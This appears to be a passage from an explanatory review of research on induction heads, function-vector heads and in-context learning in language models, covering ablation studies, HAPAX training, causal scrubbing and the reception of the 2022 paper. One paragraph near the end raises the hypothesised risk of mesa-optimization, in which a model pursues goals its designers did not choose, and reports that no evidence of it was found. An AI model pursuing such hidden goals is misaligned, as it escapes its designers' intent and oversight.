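In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

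### Why the two measures disagree

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) found the same split between the measures in three models: a grown model, an ordinary model of the same size, and a looped model that applied some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference.

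The same study measured how much removing 9% of the heads hurt prediction at each position in a 4,096-token context. The effect of removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the first few tokens. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing, which makes sense because a longer text contains more repetitions to copy. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important for predicting later tokens, but in the ordinary model function-vector heads remained more important throughout.

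This pattern explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that removing some heads raises the loss by 0.2 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token. The model is clearly worse, but its token-loss difference is unchanged because the two increases cancel. If removing other heads raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the difference shrinks by 0.15 nats. The token-loss difference therefore detects mechanisms whose benefit grows with context length, as that of induction heads does. It can miss a mechanism that recognises the task or type of text early and helps equally from then on.

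### Training a model without rewarding copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether other abilities need induction heads to develop. It used a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The method leaves a token out of the loss if the pair formed by that token and the one before it has already occurred in the context. If "Mr D" appears twice, the model still reads the second "D", but its prediction of that "D" doesn't count toward the loss.

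They trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The HAPAX model's loss excluded 31.7% of those tokens. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, in relative terms. The HAPAX model also showed no phase change. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached prefix-matching scores above 0.8, while in the HAPAX model only one head did, and only gradually.

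The authors then tested abstractive tasks, where the model must produce an answer rather than copy it, such as naming Cairo after seeing other countries with their capitals. Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples anyway, so the authors also ran a version that excluded it:

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
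|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| **All 34** | **20.6%** | **19.5%** | **15.1%** | **22.1%** |

The two models performed nearly equally well on the standard test, and HAPAX did better when copying could not help. When the answer was excluded, both began to improve at about the same point in training. The ability to do these tasks evidently did not depend on the sudden formation of strong induction heads.

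The lead of 22.1% to 15.1% probably exaggerates what the HAPAX model gained. Whenever a token recurs and the next position still counts towards the loss, the next token must differ from every token that followed the earlier occurrences. Training therefore penalizes copying, which helps in a test where the correct answer is never among the examples. Some heads learned to work against copying. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the correct token's logit in the HAPAX model, compared with two in the ordinary one. This bias is unlikely to explain all of HAPAX's advantage, because HAPAX also did better on the linguistic and translation tasks, where excluding the answer made almost no difference.

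Leaving out nearly a third of the tokens might have weakened copying simply by reducing the amount of training. But a control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random continued repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. This control covers the period when copying normally emerges, but not the rest of training.

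The HAPAX results also suggest that the sudden rise in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues observed was mostly copying. The ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped as usual, while the HAPAX model's got worse over training. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only tokens that literal copying could not predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared.

Weak induction heads remained, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn abstractive tasks with no induction heads. Even an untrained model has a slight tendency towards prefix matching, and its highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122 when it was given the output of a trained layer that contained a previous-token head. Function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX and still mattered for the abstractive tasks. This weakens the suggestion that function-vector heads need strong induction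 heads as precursors, but the weak ones may have been enough. Heads that copy whole words or concepts also formed, and the training did not target them.

The main results come from a single random seed, although two further runs on different hardware and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The accuracies are also low, especially in translation, so the experiment covers the early stages of these abilities and its results may not hold for more capable models.

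### Training a model on extra copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, made the opposite change. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute for all models of a given size. For some models, they mixed short sequences of random tokens and their repeats into the text, most often at the start of training.

In the two smaller sizes, the extra copying made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the stronger early-layer induction heads. The additional induction activity did not reliably improve few-shot performance. Results on 14 standard benchmarks were about the same with and without it, and on 19 simpler few-shot tasks the largest model did clearly better with natural text alone. Part of that advantage may come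 from training on more natural text, since the random sequences replaced some of it in the other model.

Removing the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer still reduced performance on the simpler tasks. In the largest model trained on natural text alone, the score fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when random heads were removed. In the version trained with extra copying, it fell by 14.5%, compared with 2.6%. Sabry and Belz infer that the added heads were partly redundant, so the number and strength of a model's induction heads are a poor guide to how much it relies on them. They did not exclude function-vector heads from the removal, so some of the drop may have come from losing heads that served both functions.

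## Examining single heads, and how the paper was received

Ablation shows how much a model depends on a head, but not what the head does with ordinary text. The fourth and fifth of the 2022 paper's six arguments are based on examining individual heads instead. They support the "fuzzy" part of the hypothesis, that a circuit for copying exact tokens can also translate or match abstract patterns.

### Three heads from the largest model

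Olsson and colleagues picked three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model and showed each at work on a short text. They counted all three as induction heads because of their scores on repeated random tokens:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The paper tested the literal copying head on the opening of *Harry Potter*, with the first sentences repeated at the end. The head predicted "Dursley" and "a small son" by attending to their earlier occurrences, and it continued to predict this way throughout the repeated sentences.

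The text used to test the translation head gave one sentence in English, French and German. At each word, the head attended to the word in the earlier version whose meaning should come next, so its attention jumped where the word order differed. It did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, and the authors guessed that later layers process its output further. With a copying score of 0.20, the head fits their own definition only weakly. It is good evidence that a head can match words across languages, but weaker evidence that the same head produces the translation.

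For the pattern-matching head, the authors invented a small classification task. Each line has two words and a label: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. Suppose the text contains these lines:

- June grape: 1
- purple frog: 2
- July bird: 0
- blue pear: 3
- March snake:

The answer is 0. Literal induction from the last colon is no help, because every earlier label also follows a colon. Matching whole words can even mislead. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to the label of "April fish", which is correct, and not to that of "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to another category. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to correct positions. Attention spread evenly over the labels would put about 25% there. (The paper places this head in layer 8 in one passage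 and layer 26 in another, so its depth is uncertain.)

These examples prove that a head can match literal prefixes and abstract patterns. They do not show how common such heads are, because Olsson and colleagues chose them for their interesting behaviour. They also do not show how much the model needs these heads, because nobody removed them to see whether its translations got worse. The authors claimed only "plausibility" for this argument.

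### From the mechanism to in-context learning

The fifth argument is based on how the circuit works. An induction head finds an earlier case that resembles the present one and predicts the same outcome, a method statisticians call nearest-neighbour prediction. A longer context contains more earlier cases, so the head's predictions should improve as the text goes on, and the token-loss difference measures this kind of improvement. In the two-layer model, the team had worked out the head's behaviour from the weights, so the argument there does not depend on observing the head run.

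This is strong evidence that induction heads produce some in-context learning, but it doesn't show how much. For the larger claim, Olsson and colleagues argued by elimination. The only other explanation they could see in a two-layer attention-only model was the simple copying head, but one-layer models also have these heads and their in-context learning never jumps. They rated this argument as weak evidence and did not extend it to models with MLP layers, where many more explanations are possible.

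They also conjectured that the circuit could handle abstract patterns with little change. A fuzzy version would keep the form of the attention score but replace the token at each position $i$ with $\varphi_i$, which stands for whatever earlier layers have worked out about that position:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \varphi_i^\top\, W\, \varphi_{j-1}$$

If earlier layers represent "temple" and "Tempel" alike, the head will match them as the same token. Literal copying is then a special case, like translating English into English. Olsson et al. expected complex heads, unlike simple ones, to match more than one preceding token and to match and copy abstract features, but they could not yet check this in large models.

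### How well the simple circuit explains a simple model

The paper was published with replications by two outside researchers. Adam Scherlis, who tested the idealised attention patterns described earlier, also noticed that the induction head's OV circuit did some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings, even in a two-layer model. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, an open model family. Lieberum found likely induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers onward, so the heads are not unique to Anthropic's models. Lieberum also trained models on a synthetic dataset, where they learned induction with a context of four tokens, and suspected that the minimum length depends more on the data than on the model. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, longer contexts than this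 were still too short.

In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test. The experimenter treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which internal values do not matter, and replaces those values with ones from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

For *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with two induction heads. They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction is especially useful. The normal loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The team then asked how much of this gap of 0.053 each explanation could recover. They tested the inputs to the heads' queries, keys and values separately, then all together:

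| What the induction heads may use | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard circuit: current token for the query, previous-token head for the key, attended token for the value | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
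| As in the third row, with three of those heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovered barely a third of the gap. It was nearly right about what the heads copy, but much less complete about what determines where they attend. Part of the missing information came from first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. The previous-token head also didn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, it skipped the apostrophe and attended to "I".

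The 35% and Scherlis's 65% are compatible, because Scherlis idealised only the attention pattern, while the scrubbing experiment restricted all the information entering the heads. The scrubbing experiment also covers only one small model, and the recovered share was lower when the team included all tokens. Some of the 2022 paper's authors guessed roughly the right result when the team described the experiment to them, so they evidently knew that the textbook circuit was a simplification. Still, the fifth argument relies on knowing the mechanism, which was incompletely understood even in the simplest models that have it. The refinements do go in the direction the conjecture predicted, towards matches on several tokens and on information from earlier heads.

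### Matching by meaning

Direct evidence for the conjecture in a large model came from Anthropic three years later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the vectors inside Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are components that researchers can often label, such as "first name". An attention score is a product of two vectors, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

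$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_{a,b} f_a^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, g_b + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_a$ are the features at the current position and $g_b$ are those at the earlier one. The largest terms indicate why the head attended where it did.

The researchers gave the model "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The relevant heads matched partly on any name and partly on the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature on "Sally" in those heads' attention calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. With "Aunt Mary Sue", the literal match on "Mary" and the match on kinship each added to the attention score independently. Literal and fuzzy matching can therefore operate together.

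The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because later heads could no longer compensate for the change. For the same reason, experiments that remove a few heads and let the rest adjust may underestimate how much those heads matter.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in the same model that does induction on rhyme. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream" and predicted a line break. The head matched a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after that sound. It then copied an ordinary line break, as a literal induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, or "aunt" with "uncle". Literal copying was common among induction heads in early layers, and fuzzier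 matching was common among those in middle layers.

The rhyme head supports the part of the conjecture about matching. It still copies a literal token, whereas translation also requires a head to copy something more abstract.

### Copying words and copying tokens

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy something more abstract than single tokens, and found some that carry a whole word at once. "Waxwing", for example, might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time raises the probability of "w" when the word is about to recur. If the head's output at that point also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it has probably carried the whole word. Feucht and colleagues scored every head in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on both kinds of copying. The top-scoring heads for each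 were mostly different, and the two scores were uncorrelated. The token heads attended to the next token, as induction heads should, while the whole-word heads, which the paper calls concept heads, tended to attend to the end of the next word.

The team then gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, and applied mean ablation to selected heads. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads damaged the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but left exact copying intact. Removing token heads ruined the copying of random tokens, but the model could still translate. The model could copy English words after losing either kind of head. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in an equivalent form. Removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B,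 and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

The information carried by the concept heads seems to be largely independent of language. The researchers took these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The same experiment with function-vector heads changed the output language and kept the meaning.

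This supports fuzzy copying but counts against the fourth argument's suggestion that the same heads do both kinds of copying. There is some overlap, since one of Llama-2-7B's best token-copying heads also attended to the ends of words, and several concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had copied single tokens earlier in training. But most concept heads probably don't meet the 2022 definition, which requires attention to the next token.

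However, literal induction heads can be more flexible than the basic circuit suggests. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences in which the same token has different successors in different contexts. In a simplified example, the blocks "b c a" and "c b a" repeat in random order. The token "c" is followed by "a" in the first block and "b" in the second, so a head that attends to every earlier successor of "c" cannot determine which comes next. The real sequences used more tokens and blocks, and a harder version arranged the blocks into larger repeating units.

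Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences from context alone. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. Among the induction heads, only those in later layers had learned to pick the successor from the right context.

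The later heads depended on others that carry information about preceding tokens. After Saanum and colleagues removed one such head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it could rarely pick the right one. The same model also used context to choose between "San Antonio" and "San Francisco" in ordinary sentences. Induction therefore extends well beyond simple repetition, but the correct token had always appeared earlier in the text. They left open whether the circuit could learn abstract relationships from a few examples.

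### Reception

The first press coverage was careful. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) quoted Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, as saying that the work was "not purporting to explain the entire mechanism". Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture made a broader claim: "The thing they found in toy models translates to the larger models." Induction heads do exist in larger models, but the paper had only correlational evidence that they account for most in-context learning there. The paper's authors thank Hilton for detailed correspondence about it, so he was not a complete outsider.

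Neel Nanda, a co-author who had since left Anthropic, did much to explain the paper to newcomers, including in a video with Charles Frye, *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda said that induction heads "seem to be a big part of the reason" for in-context learning, which he defined as using text from far back in the prompt. Both his cautious wording and his definition match the paper's.

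Some alignment researchers feared that in-context learning might involve mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs its own optimization process, possibly towards goals its designers did not choose. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of this and pointed to induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning in small models. This is at most mildly reassuring, because their experiments were not designed to detect mesa-optimization.

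Later papers preserved the 2022 paper's hedges unevenly. Yin and Steinhardt write at one point that earlier researchers "hypothesized" induction circuits to be the primary mechanism, but elsewhere they cite the paper for a "prevailing view of induction heads as the key mechanism for few-shot ICL" (in-context learning). The 2022 paper had offered a tentative hypothesis about a different measure. Feucht and colleagues write that prior work "has argued" for a broad role, and Saanum and colleagues use similar wording, though they describe the 2022 paper as a study of a two-layer model. These papers often keep the hedge in some form, but they less often report which measure the 2022 paper used and what range of models it covered. Without those details, a reader can easily mistake strong evidence about small models for evidence about few-shot learning in large ones.

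Demidov and Goswami (2024) present the paper's ablation results in their course notes, *Induction*, without mentioning that the results cover only small models. Demidov praises the paper's tables of evidence but objects that its measure of in-context learning shows little about performance on concrete tasks.

The paper's most widely used contribution may be the prefix-matching score, which many researchers now call the induction score. Yin and Steinhardt computed it with TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, and Saanum and colleagues used a similar test to choose which heads to remove. Luger and colleagues applied the score to ordinary text and still found it useful, but warned that it does not measure fuzzy induction because it counts only matches between identical tokens.

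Removing the heads with the highest scores may therefore leave many fuzzy heads in place. Some of these may count as function-vector heads, since the strongest concept-copying head was also the strongest function-vector head in both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested.
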